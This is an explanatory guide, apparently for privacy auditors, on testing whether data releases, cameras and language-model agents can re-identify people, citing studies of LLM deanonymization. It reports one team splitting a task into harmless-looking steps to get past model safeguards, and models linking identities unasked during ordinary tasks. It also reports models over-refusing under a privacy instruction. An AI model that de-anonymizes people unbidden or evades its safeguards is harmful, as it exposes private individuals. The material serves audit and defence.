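Estimating w is the hard part in practice, because traits can be correlated. If 1% of customers wear red boots and 1% carry a red bag, the share who do both could be closer to one in 100 than one in 10,000, since people who like red may buy both. Multiplying the two percentages gives the lower figure because it assumes the choices are independent. An auditor who sets w too low will mistake lucky guesses for ability.

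The formula also works for data that isn't in tables. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) applies it to voices, treating everything associated with one speaker as a row. For the shop camera, the predicate could be "this face's embedding lies within a distance of 2 from the stored one", and w would be the chance that a random stranger's face satisfies it.

### Security against predicate singling out

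In a predicate singling out attack, the attacker sees only what a company releases, such as a blurred table, a set of statistics or an interface to a neural network, and uses it to write a predicate. The predicate isolates somebody if it fits exactly one person in the original data, and the attack must achieve this much more often than the baseline rate.

Cohen and Nissim call a release process secure if, for every attacker and every population, the following holds for predicates of weight up to a chosen limit:

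chance of success ≤ e^ε · baseline + δ

Here ε and δ are small allowances for doing better than luck. In the main version of the definition, ε is zero and the predicates are so rare that the baseline is practically zero too, so any appreciable success rate counts as a failure. Altman and colleagues give 10% as an example of "appreciable". For regulation, they suggest a rarity threshold between 0.1% and 1% and would treat a relative increase of between 5% and 20% as large, but they consider the exact numbers a policy choice.

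The test has to use the original data, because a release can look safe when it isn't. For example, a program that printed every record twice would have no unique records in its output but would reveal all the data. Altman and colleagues suspect that confusion on this point may explain why the Article 29 Working Party thought k-anonymity prevented singling out.

### Why k-anonymity fails

A program blurs or deletes traits that an outsider might know, for example by changing an age of 42 to "40s", until each record matches at least k − 1 others on those traits. Typical values of k are 5 and 10.

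However, k people can share a description that fits almost nobody else. Altman and colleagues imagine a table with the dates of each patient's thirty visits to the doctor, some exact and some blurred into ranges. Ten patients have the same entries, but a random person would almost certainly not fit all thirty. An attacker can add a guess to this shared description, such as that the second visit, listed as 1–10 February, took place on 1 February. If the guess fits about one person in ten, it isolates a member of the group with probability B(10, 1/10), or about 39%. The full description is even less likely to fit a random person than the published one, so its baseline is practically zero. The attacker can beat that baseline because the table already supplies a description that picks out the group, and the guess only has to separate one member from the other nine.

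In a cruder example, a program sorts fifty random nine-digit passport numbers into groups of ten and replaces each number with its group's range, from the lowest number to the highest. The table is 10-anonymous, but the ends of the five ranges are ten real passport numbers, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random holder. Altman and colleagues say that experts would be very unlikely to do this, and that a carefully made k-anonymous table may resist such attacks. An auditor still has to attack the table, because a vendor's statement that its data are k-anonymous doesn't settle whether anyone can be singled out.

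### Why differential privacy succeeds

Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output barely depends on any one person. Formally, take two datasets, x and x′, that differ in only one person's record. A process M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) is in S] + δ

A description that isolates someone against the odds must fit the dataset much better than it fits the wider population. Differential privacy limits this overfitting. Cohen and Nissim prove that a description based on a differentially private output fits a given person in the data with an average probability of at most e^ε · w + δ, where w is the probability that it fits a random person from the population. This bound is little more than w if ε and δ are small. The chance that the description fits anyone among n people is at most n times this bound. If ε is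 0.5 and δ is negligible, a baseline of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.17%.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. When ε is 50, the factor e^ε has 22 digits and the limit is useless, yet the process still meets the formal definition of security against predicate singling out. Altman and colleagues treat this as evidence that meeting the definition isn't enough to make data anonymous. A vendor that advertises differential privacy should therefore disclose its ε and state whether the noise hides a person or only a single event, because noise that hides one visit to a shop may not hide a customer who comes every day.

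### Safe parts that fail together

Altman and colleagues describe a headmaster who wants to publish exactly how many of her 527 students qualify for a physics course. The count must be one of 528 numbers, so an attacker could guess it with a 1 in 528 chance. Knowing the count can therefore multiply the attacker's chance of identifying a student by at most 528. If the attacker uses a very rare predicate, that chance is practically zero even after the increase, so publishing a single count is safe.

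Many counts together can reveal one student's record. A headmaster who can ask how many of her school's 527 students fit a description can try descriptions that each fit about one student in 527 until one returns a count of 1, which should take about three attempts. She then asks how many students fit that description and have also missed at least 15 days of school. The answer is 1 if that student has, and 0 otherwise. By repeating this with other questions, she can learn the student's entire record. In a larger population, thirty independent questions that each split the population in half would produce a description that fits about one person in a billion.

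Hiding small counts doesn't prevent this. The attacker can ask how many students fit the description or were born on an even date, then subtract the number born on an even date. Both counts are large, but the difference is 1 if the student fits and was born on an odd date. Cohen and Nissim show that one extra count is enough to adapt the attack this way.

Cohen and Nissim also prove that two releases can together allow predicate singling out when neither does alone. In their example, one process publishes a random-looking key extracted from part of the dataset, and another publishes one person's record encrypted with the same key. Anyone with both outputs can decrypt the record. They admit that this pair is contrived. The attack with counts is more worrying because many ordinary statistics and machine learning methods rely on counts.

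The same thing can happen with a product assembled from harmless parts. Suppose the shop camera's dashboard shows only totals, but the manager can filter them by time, door and coat colour. She narrows the filters until one visitor remains, then checks each shelf to see where that visitor stopped. The vendor could truthfully say that every number on the dashboard is a total. Separate tests of the parts can't show that the product is safe, so the auditor has to test everything that one operator can use together, including repeated queries.

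Differential privacy handles combined releases better because the privacy losses add up predictably. Two queries with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 1. An auditor can ask the vendor for the total ε across all releases about the same people, and ask what happens when that total reaches its limit.

### The EdX students

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, challenged two arguments for k-anonymity: that the known attacks had succeeded against badly prepared data, and that the method would protect people if its users treated every trait as one outsiders might know.

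The theoretical part of the paper introduces "downcoding", which recovers details that a program has blurred by exploiting the fact that a good program blurs no more than it must. Suppose two records form a group in a 2-anonymous table, and the program has hidden whether each person is old. If both were old, or neither, the program could have left the value visible, so one must be old and the other not. Cohen proved that, for some populations, an attacker can recover much of the hidden detail from the output of any program that blurs as little as possible within a fixed hierarchy, such as city, state and country, even if the program treats every trait as identifying. The attacker can then isolate many people at once with near certainty, instead of one person 37% of the time. The proofs show that k-anonymity's protection depends on the data, but they don't show that every real table is vulnerable,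 because they use specially constructed populations.

The practical part used a real dataset that Harvard and MIT had published, with the records of 476,532 students from their online learning platform, EdX. Experts had made the data 5-anonymous separately for each of 17 overlapping sets of traits. One set listed the courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the others covered a single course and included gender, year of birth, country and the number of forum posts.

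When Cohen combined the sets, 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Some had left out details such as their gender or year of birth, which made matches ambiguous, but 9,125 remained unique whatever the missing values were. The numbers of forum posts across all courses were enough to distinguish 120 students. Even the list of courses wasn't 5-anonymous by itself, probably because the team had deleted some records after checking it.

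People often list certificates on LinkedIn, but not the courses they gave up. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting tools and searched for 135 students whose certificates, with at most one other trait, made them unique. The search re-identified three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. An ethics board had ruled out contacting them, so Cohen could not confirm the matches, but estimated with 90–95% confidence that they were correct. Most of the doubt came from inferring ages and locations from the profiles.

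Three out of 135 is only 2%, but that rate doesn't measure how many EdX students an attacker could find, because the 135 had unusually distinctive records and Cohen could see only some LinkedIn profiles. The low rate doesn't make the three matches doubtful, since the descriptions were so rare that chance is unlikely to explain them. A dataset can also fail the legal test if it exposes even one person.

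### Comparing with people outside the data

The baseline formula requires an auditor to know how common each description is in the population. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by using a control group. Its tool, Anonymeter, tests synthetic data, which are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones.

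Suppose the camera's vendor sells "synthetic customers" based on the records of real ones. Before training the model, the vendor sets aside some real records at random as a control group. The auditor then uses the synthetic data to guess facts about people in both groups, such as their postcodes. Correct guesses about the control group can only come from general patterns or luck, because the model never had those people's records. Anonymeter corrects for them as follows:

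risk = (attack − control) / (1 − control)

If the guesses are right for 12% of the people whose records the model used and for 4% of the control group, the risk is 0.08/0.96, or 8.3%. The denominator is the improvement a perfect attacker would make over the control rate. In Giomi and colleagues' example, the rates are 90% and 80%. The difference is ten percentage points out of a possible twenty, so the risk is 50%.

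The strength of the evidence also depends on how many people are tested. Anonymeter reports a confidence interval for each rate. With 100 people in each group, the 95% intervals would be about 7% to 20% for the attack and 2% to 10% for the control, which overlap. With 1,000 people in each group, they would be about 10% to 14% and 3% to 5%, and the gap would be much stronger evidence that the synthetic data leak information about the people in the original data.

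Anonymeter also makes random guesses. If the real attack does no better than these, the tool treats the attack as a failure and excludes the result instead of reporting no risk. Auditors should do the same, because a bad attack reveals nothing about the system. Even a good attack gives only a lower limit on the risk, since somebody may later find a better one. Differential privacy gives an upper limit.

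Tests of isolation need a further adjustment if the control group is smaller than the group it is compared with. Under the baseline formula, a description that fits one person in a million is about ten times as likely to isolate someone among 10,000 people as among 1,000. Comparing the groups without correcting for size would therefore exaggerate the risk. Anonymeter includes this correction.

The EDPB's comparison with and without John Smith's record applies the same idea to one person. Suppose a tool is 85% confident that Smith is a vegetarian when his record is in the data. If removing the record lowers the confidence to 84%, the record hardly mattered, but a drop to 10% would show that the inference relied on it. The EDPB prefers to trace how an inference arises and suggests this comparison when the process is too opaque to trace. If the original data no longer exist, the company can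 try to show that the same conclusion could be drawn from general knowledge.

Repeating the comparison for many people takes a lot of computation if each person requires a new model. Giomi and colleagues criticise an earlier testing method for this reason. The comparison is easier for the shop camera, because the auditor can delete a returning visitor's embedding and send her in again. If the greeting disappears and the auditor changed nothing else, the greeting depended on her record.

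Comparing a tool's guesses with those for a control group measures an average, which may hide an exposed individual. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that a correct guess about one person needn't count against the data if precision across a group stays below the baseline, because there will always be some correct guesses. That is reasonable when an attacker can't tell which guesses are right. But if a tool gives a confidence score and is nearly always right about its ten most confident guesses, the auditor should compare those ten separately with a baseline for equally confident guesses about the control group.

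### When few people have a match

A system can do much better than chance and still get most of its identifications wrong. Precision, the share of its identifications that are right, also depends on how many of the people tested have a true match to find.

Suppose the camera greets 90% of returning visitors and wrongly greets 1% of strangers. Among 1,000 visitors, it would perform as follows:

| Returning visitors | Correct greetings | Wrong greetings | Precision |
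|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 8% |

The camera is the same in every row, and its recall stays at 90%. Precision falls because there are more strangers to confuse with a shrinking number of regulars. If π is the share of visitors who have been there before, r the recall and f the rate at which the camera greets strangers, then:

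precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

A vendor can make a product look precise by testing it only on people in its database, because the test then includes no strangers who could be mistaken for returning visitors. A critic can make the same product look useless by testing it on a crowd with hardly any returning visitors. The auditor should use the shop's actual share of returning visitors, or report precision for several plausible shares.

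The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If each comparison has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly matching a stranger, a stranger compared with 5,000 stored embeddings has a 39% chance of at least one false match. A camera that worked well in its first week may therefore misidentify many more strangers after a year, unless the vendor tightens the threshold or deletes old embeddings.

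A system with low precision can still be harmful. In the third row of the table, the camera reduces 1,000 visitors to about 19 candidates, roughly half of whom are regulars. A shop assistant with a good memory could then pick out the regulars. This counts as identification if somebody can check the candidates by means reasonably likely to be used.

### Objections to the mathematical test

Cohen and Nissim's definition assumes that the people in a dataset are independent random draws from a population. That suits a well-designed national survey, but not data from a village or a school, where people are related and resemble one another. It also assumes that the attacker has no outside knowledge about anyone in the data, though real attackers often have some.

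Cohen and Nissim reply that both assumptions make their negative results stronger. A method that claims to anonymise any data must also work on random samples, and a method that can't stop an attacker without outside knowledge won't stop one who has it. This reply is convincing when a method fails the test, but the objection still applies when a method passes, because the method might fail with real data or against a better-informed attacker.

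They accept this limit and call their test necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't cover linkage or inference, and processes that each pass it can fail when combined. They recommend using it to disqualify methods, and combining it with other requirements before approving any.

One could also argue that the definition doesn't capture what regulators mean by singling out, because k-anonymity fails it and the Working Party had approved k-anonymity. Cohen and Nissim answer that, as far as they know, the Working Party never supported its assessment with a mathematical analysis. They also warn against defining privacy as whatever a particular technique provides, though they accept that other definitions are possible.

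Altman and colleagues argued in 2021 that a method which allows predicate singling out can't anonymise data under the GDPR. That conclusion is harder to defend under the EDPB's 2026 draft, which allows a unique record, like the cinema form, to be anonymous. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) notes that the academic literature also distinguishes singling out a record from connecting it with a person. A rare description can make that connection easier. If it fits only one person in a billion, it probably fits nobody else in the country, so anyone who already knows those facts about a customer could recognise her record.

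## Testing whether the system can re-identify people

The most direct way to find out whether a system can re-identify people is to try it. A tester gets the material and access that a plausible attacker would have, tries to identify the people, and checks the answers against their true identities.

Researchers have tested for decades whether people can be re-identified from anonymized data. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that a ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries under pseudonyms, and journalists identified one user from her searches. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public profiles on the film site IMDb. A 2013 study of mobile phone data found that four locations single out 95% of people, a finding that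 EU regulators cited in 2014.

These attacks needed either structured data or a skilled investigator with plenty of time. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that this difficulty protected most people who write under pseudonyms, and that language models have removed much of it.

### Choosing the intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends imagining a "motivated intruder". *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, part of the ICO's anonymisation guidance, calls this test "a good starting point". The law firm RPC dates the guidance to 28 March 2025 in *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

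*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody. This person can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and can question people who may know more, but has no specialist knowledge and doesn't commit crimes. For valuable data, the ICO recommends considering an intruder with better skills and tools.

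If only certain people can reach the data, the intruder should be one of them. For the shop camera, that could be the manager or one of the vendor's engineers.

The intruder's budget and outside information can change the result considerably. In a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics, researchers looked for 50 people in each of two survey datasets. They spent about three hours searching the web for each person, and longer on the 20 who were most visible online. In the Labour Force Survey, they made six correct one-to-one matches using open information. Adding commercial data, on which the team spent about £13 per person, raised that to 12. In the other survey, using a code for each respondent's small area raised the number of correct matches from one to 18.

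An intruder's personal acquaintance with people in the data also matters. When 30 of the statistics office's recruits tried to identify people in the published results of the 2021 census, they made 81 claims, of which 40 were correct. Most of the claims concerned family and friends. Research ethics boards may forbid attempts to identify acquaintances, as d'Entremont and colleagues' board did, so a test may produce few identifications because it left out the most likely intruders. The auditor should record such exclusions.

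The auditor should also log all the hours, money and tools the tester used, including on failed attempts. Another team spent 170 hours trying to re-identify 500 patients from a clinical study report and found only six suspected matches, all doubtful. People without specialist knowledge can now use an AI agent for a few dollars, so the tester should have the agents they could buy.

### Getting known answers

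To score the test, auditors need to know who the anonymous people in it are, but people who hide their names haven't published that information. Unmasking them to get it would harm the people the audit should protect. Auditors can avoid this in several ways, but each can distort the result.

| Source of known answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Public profiles, after the tester removes names and links | People who published their names may reveal more than people who hide them |
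| Two halves of one person's posts or visits | The halves may be more alike than two separate accounts |
| Tables about invented people | The tables may be smaller and tidier than real ones |
| Invented texts that contain facts about real people | The facts have to be public, so these people are easier to find than most |
| The data holder's own records, if it checks the guesses and reports only totals | The auditor has to trust the holder and can't examine individual cases |
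| Volunteers | They may behave differently from ordinary visitors |

Volunteers are the best subjects for testing the shop camera. The auditor could send in 50 on a Tuesday and bring them back on Friday among 50 first-time visitors. Some should return in the same clothes and others in different ones, and a few should swap coats. The auditor knows which greetings are right, nobody is identified against their will, and the vendor can delete the embeddings afterwards.

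### Candidates and abstentions

The size of the candidate pool affects the result, since a guess between two people will be right half the time. The camera should therefore search all the embeddings a shop would normally have stored, not only those of the 50 volunteers. Some of the people in the test should have no match, because precision depends on the share of people who have one.

The test should also allow the system to give no answer. If it forces a guess every time, a system that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will look as unreliable as one that can't. The auditor should count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

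Lermen and colleagues did this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, account handles and other direct identifiers. They gave each summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to find the person. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it abstained 86 times. (These figures add up to 337, not 338.) It found 67% of the people, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

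A larger experiment went in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Language models summarised the profiles, picked the most similar candidates, compared them and gave each proposed match a confidence score. An attacker can get higher precision, but lower recall, by requiring a higher score. At 99% precision, the models found 45.1% of the accounts, whereas an adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%. The 45.1% isn't very stable, because a separate series of runs on pools of different sizes gave 33.0% for the full pool.

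In the same series, the task gets harder slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates, though nobody has tested that.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the people in them had once made their identities public. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page doesn't mind being found, and has probably written more freely about jobs, employers and cities than somebody who wants to stay hidden. Those details remain in the posts after the link is removed. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may therefore be lower for genuinely pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply, because a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

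Even if they are right, the agent's precision may be lower for more cautious users. Suppose it tried 338 such users and named the wrong person 25 times, as before, but correctly identified only 25. Half of its answers would then be wrong, instead of a tenth. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that cheap, automated re-identification works on people who write openly about their lives, and weaker evidence that it works on people who are more careful.

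A system that can't identify one person may still narrow the candidates to a few. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes measuring how long the system's shortlist must be to contain the right person with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist for a hospital's anonymised case summary has only three patients, the hospital can remove more details or withhold the summary. An auditor can use the same measure for a product that ranks candidates and leaves the final choice to its user.

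### Ordinary tasks and explicit requests

A vendor may truthfully say that its product has no identification function even though the product identifies people while doing something else. A model can even gain this ability from training for another purpose. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that turn brain scans into embeddings. Nobody had trained them to recognise patients, but on one of the two datasets even the lowest-risk model had a re-identification rate above 89%.

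An auditor should give the system the same data twice, once with an ordinary task and once with an explicit request to identify somebody. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much the explicit request matters.

They began with explicit requests, using the old Netflix data. They drew 1,000 users at random and took between two and eight film ratings from each. To imitate what an outsider might remember imperfectly, they changed about half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. AI agents had to find the matching user among the 1,000 without web access. The researchers gave the agents only general instructions in plain language, while the older method relied on rules that experts had tuned by hand. The table gives the share of users each method linked correctly. The agents' figures are averages over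 three random samples.

| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as the experts' method. With only two, GPT-5 did much better than that method and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, although Claude's results varied widely between samples. Ko and colleagues found that Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used small clues such as how close the dates were. This matters to an auditor because the agents needed no specialist, so the ICO's intruder, who has no specialist knowledge, can now get much the same result by asking an agent.

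Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark to study ordinary tasks. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with identified people and one with anonymous people. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of which are rare enough to narrow the search sharply, and each table has four attributes of its own. The benchmark has 60 pairs of tables. The shared attributes are personal traits in 20 pairs, places and times in another 20, and a mix of the two in the remaining 20.

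The researchers used every pair with three requests. In one example, a shop has a table of its customers' purchases and a table of anonymous product reviews. The ordinary request is to find out whether customers who review more also spend more in the long run. The explicit request is to find any customers who appear in both tables. The targeted request is to find one named customer's anonymous reviews. The ranges below cover the three kinds of attributes.

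| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 25–50% | 0–25% | 70–80% |
| Explicit, nobody named | 40–65% | 80–90% | 85–100% |
| Explicit, target named | 60–80% | 65–95% | 95–100% |

Claude 4.5 identified the right person in most cases, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5 had nearly the same ability but rarely used it unless asked. An auditor who gave GPT-5 only ordinary tasks would have badly underestimated its ability. Explicit requests alone would not have shown how differently the two models behaved in everyday use.

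It is debatable how ordinary these tasks were. Ko and colleagues designed each one to require both tables, and wrote the conversations to draw out any guess about identity, so the models had some reason to compare records. But the models could complete the tasks without linking anyone. GPT-5 linked nobody in most cases and still scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for usefulness, which measures whether it completed the task.

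Some of the lower scores came from refusals. When the request named a target and the tables shared places and times, GPT-5's rate fell to 65%, largely because it refused a quarter of the requests. The smaller model, o4-mini, rarely refused. When it failed, it had usually missed the clues or chosen the wrong person. To tell refusals from mistakes, the auditor should read the transcripts of failed attempts.

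### Adding a privacy instruction

Ko and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction that a product's operator could add to the model's settings. It told the model not to link records through shared attributes, to refuse requests to identify anyone, and to offer overall statistics instead. The table shows the average rates before and after the instruction was added.

| Request | Claude 4.5: linked | Claude 4.5: usefulness | GPT-5: linked | GPT-5: usefulness |
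|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.77 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Explicit, nobody named | 0.92 → 0.07 | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Explicit, target named | 0.98 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.45 | 0.85 → 0.02 | 0.87 → 0.82 |

On ordinary tasks, the instruction prevented most linking with little loss of usefulness. When the request was to find a specific person, Claude 4.5's usefulness fell by more than half, which Ko and colleagues attribute to excessive refusals. On the same kind of request, GPT-5 stopped linking almost entirely but still did most of the remaining work.

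This test favoured the instruction, because its wording described exactly the two kinds of tables the models were then given. An auditor should run the test with and without the instruction that the product actually contains. The difference between the results shows how much the system's behaviour depends on a setting that somebody could change.

### How far the InferLink results reach

InferLink's tables have only ten records each, so picking one record from each at random would find the right pair once in 100 attempts, or once in ten if the target's own record was given. Real tables may have thousands of rows and several people with similar records, which Ko and colleagues didn't test. Every case also contained one true match, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a model would link two different people because their records are similar.

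Each percentage is based on 20 cases. If a model links the right person in 16 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and a model that links the right person in none of the 20 could still have a true rate of 16%. But the gap between the models on ordinary tasks is much too large to be chance. Across all three kinds of attributes, Claude 4.5 linked 46 of 60 people and GPT-5 linked eight. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that identification can happen as a by-product, and that its frequency varies greatly between models. It doesn't show how often identification will happen in a particular product.

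GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are also out of date. Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, in *AgentDoxx*, published in October. They wrote 822 artificial interviews around public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. They removed direct identifiers, explicitly told the models to identify the speaker, and excluded search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. Human judges couldn't tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

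The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Names that the models rated as high confidence were much more likely to be correct. For six of the setups that could search the web, 89% to 97% of those names were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all the names they gave. Turning off web search lowered the success rate, but three models still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. So a lack of internet access doesn't show that a vendor's assistant is unable to identify people.

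These rates don't apply to the general population either, because everyone in the test had a public web page. On average, a setup confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's research, employer and publications together point to one person, while a film's credits list a large cast.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. After a standard tool masked names, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the speakers. Instructing the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 95.1% to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and from 97.2% to 50.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but rose slightly for Llama 4 Maverick.

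An auditor needs the search logs as well as the final answers, because the answers left out some of what the models found. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the right name had already appeared in its search results. In 58% of them, the model still described distinguishing details, such as an occupation or employer, which might be enough for a reader to identify the speaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the correct name under the instruction but retrieved it for 62% of the interviews. Whether a model that finds a name and withholds it still has the prohibited capability depends on what the existence of a safeguard proves.

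All of Wen and Li's requests were explicit, so their test doesn't show whether the newer models also link people without being asked. An auditor has to find out whether the model inside the product does this.

### Tests without an answer key

Sometimes the auditor has to work with real material whose authors nobody will name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews about how people use AI in their work, 125 of them with scientists. Several teams have since tried to identify the speakers, with results that look very different:

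| Team | Interviews tried | People the team believes it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Tianshi Li | 24 scientists who described specific projects | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |

Li had AI agents match the scientists' projects to published papers, and divided the work into harmless-looking steps so that the models' safeguards didn't stop it. Lermen and colleagues, who describe Li's study, didn't need to divide the work this way. Their agent named 11 people, but they rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li identified.

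The success rates of 25% and 27% are not directly comparable with Wen and Li's 3.4%, because the first two teams chose interviews in which the scientists had talked about identifiable work. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and kept 53, including some in which the evidence pointed only to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. An auditor should always report how many people the tester started with and how the tester chose them.

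None of the teams could check its matches against a list of the real speakers. Wen and Li accepted a match if at least three of four runs produced the same person. This removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times. Lermen and colleagues counted 22 "refusals or abstentions" together, although a refusal is no evidence that the agent couldn't have found the person.

Ko and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the AOL search logs. They removed logs in which people had searched for their own names and chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. An agent with web search identified ten of the people, according to public evidence that the researchers checked by hand. They also tested the agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 users in their own circle. It named only one person, but the researchers could confirm that it was right.

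### Choosing whom to look for

Two studies published in November 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the search data that Google must share with its rivals, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of targets. Both used samples that Alphabet had treated with the European Commission's anonymisation measures.

D'Entremont and colleagues started with 98,501 people, many of them conference speakers. Six testers spent three weeks collecting public information about them and looking for their searches with the help of AI models. The testers submitted 1,972 suspected matches to Alphabet, which paid for the study but had no say in the design or the attacks. Alphabet confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and couldn't settle the rest. The confirmed matches amounted to 0.094% of the people, and each took an average of three hours, at a cost of about €105. The researchers considered the risk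 of identification insignificant because the rate was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance.

That limit already assumes that contracts and access controls will discourage most attacks. If all the unsettled matches were correct, which is unlikely, the rate would be 0.867%. More importantly, a low average doesn't satisfy the EDPB's test, which covers every person in the data.

In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) started with 421,314 Spanish searches in which people appeared to give their own names. They had a language model put the rarest full names first, compared the names and locations in the top 100 results with public sources, and concluded that they had re-identified about a dozen people. Separately, they had the model prioritize full names that came with health information. From the top 100 of those results, they reported identifying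 several people, including a man who had asked whether he had anxiety. All their experiments of this kind cost less than $50 in total.

The first search's rate of about 12% is more than a hundred times higher than 0.094%, but the two figures measure different things. D'Entremont and colleagues estimated the chance of finding the searches of a person chosen in advance. They deliberately excluded attacks on names that the filters had missed, which are the names Sánchez and colleagues looked for. The dozen people also account for a tiny share of the searches collected. Nobody checked them against Google's accounts, and some may be wrong, since Alphabet rejected most of the other team's suspected matches. But a rare full name in the right province is stronger evidence than a similar set of interests, so at least some of the dozen are probably correct.

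An auditor should search both from person to record and from record to person. With the shop camera, the manager could start with a customer she knows and look for that customer's visits, or start with "visitor 4,112" and look for a name. The second search may succeed for someone who paid by card on a quiet morning, even if the first fails for nearly everyone.

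## When refusals and removed training count as lacking a capability

When a system identifies nobody in a test, its maker may concede that the underlying model could identify people but say that the company has blocked or removed this ability. To decide whether the system lacks the ability, an auditor has to find out who could restore it, how much money and effort that would take, and whether the rule is meant to restrain those people.

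Suppose the shop camera's vendor switches off matching between visits, but the manager can switch it back on from a menu. If the rule is meant to protect customers from shops, the setting does very little, because the manager is the person it has to stop. It may be enough if the rule only concerns stalkers who want to know when somebody visits the shop, because they can't open the menu.

### Six kinds of measure

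The table orders the usual measures by how deeply they change the system.

| Measure | What it changes | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | What customers may do | Any customer | Ignoring the terms |
| Instructions to the model | The text that the model receives before each request | The operator, and sometimes a user | Editing the text, or finding a request that it doesn't cover |
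| Output filter | What leaves the product | Whoever runs the software, and sometimes a user | Switching it off, or finding a gap in it |
| Trained refusal | How the model tends to respond | Anyone who can retrain the model, and sometimes a user | A short retraining, or a request that gets past the refusal |
| Removal from a trained model | How easily the model can use what it learned | Anyone who can retrain the model | Often a short retraining, even on unrelated text |
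| Omission from training | What the model learns in the first place | Anyone who has the missing material | A long retraining, or supplying the material with the request |

Deeper measures aren't always harder to undo. A filter on the vendor's server may hold for years because customers can't reach it, but customers who can download and retrain a model may remove a trained refusal in less than a day. Terms of use are the weakest measure, and the EDPB and the European Commission's draft guidelines both give them little weight on their own. Instructions do little to restrain an operator, who could delete the one that stopped most of the linking in the InferLink test.

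A measure can also stop one person from using a capability but not another. In Wen and Li's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro often found the right name but withheld it when given a privacy instruction. A user who sees only the answers doesn't learn the name, but an operator who can read the search logs might.

### What a refusal proves

According to The Decoder, the image-reading version of GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had seen many pictures of them in training. It couldn't recognise people with few pictures online. So OpenAI's reported refusal rate of more than 98% reflects a block on an ability the model had, at least for celebrities. The rate doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were right.

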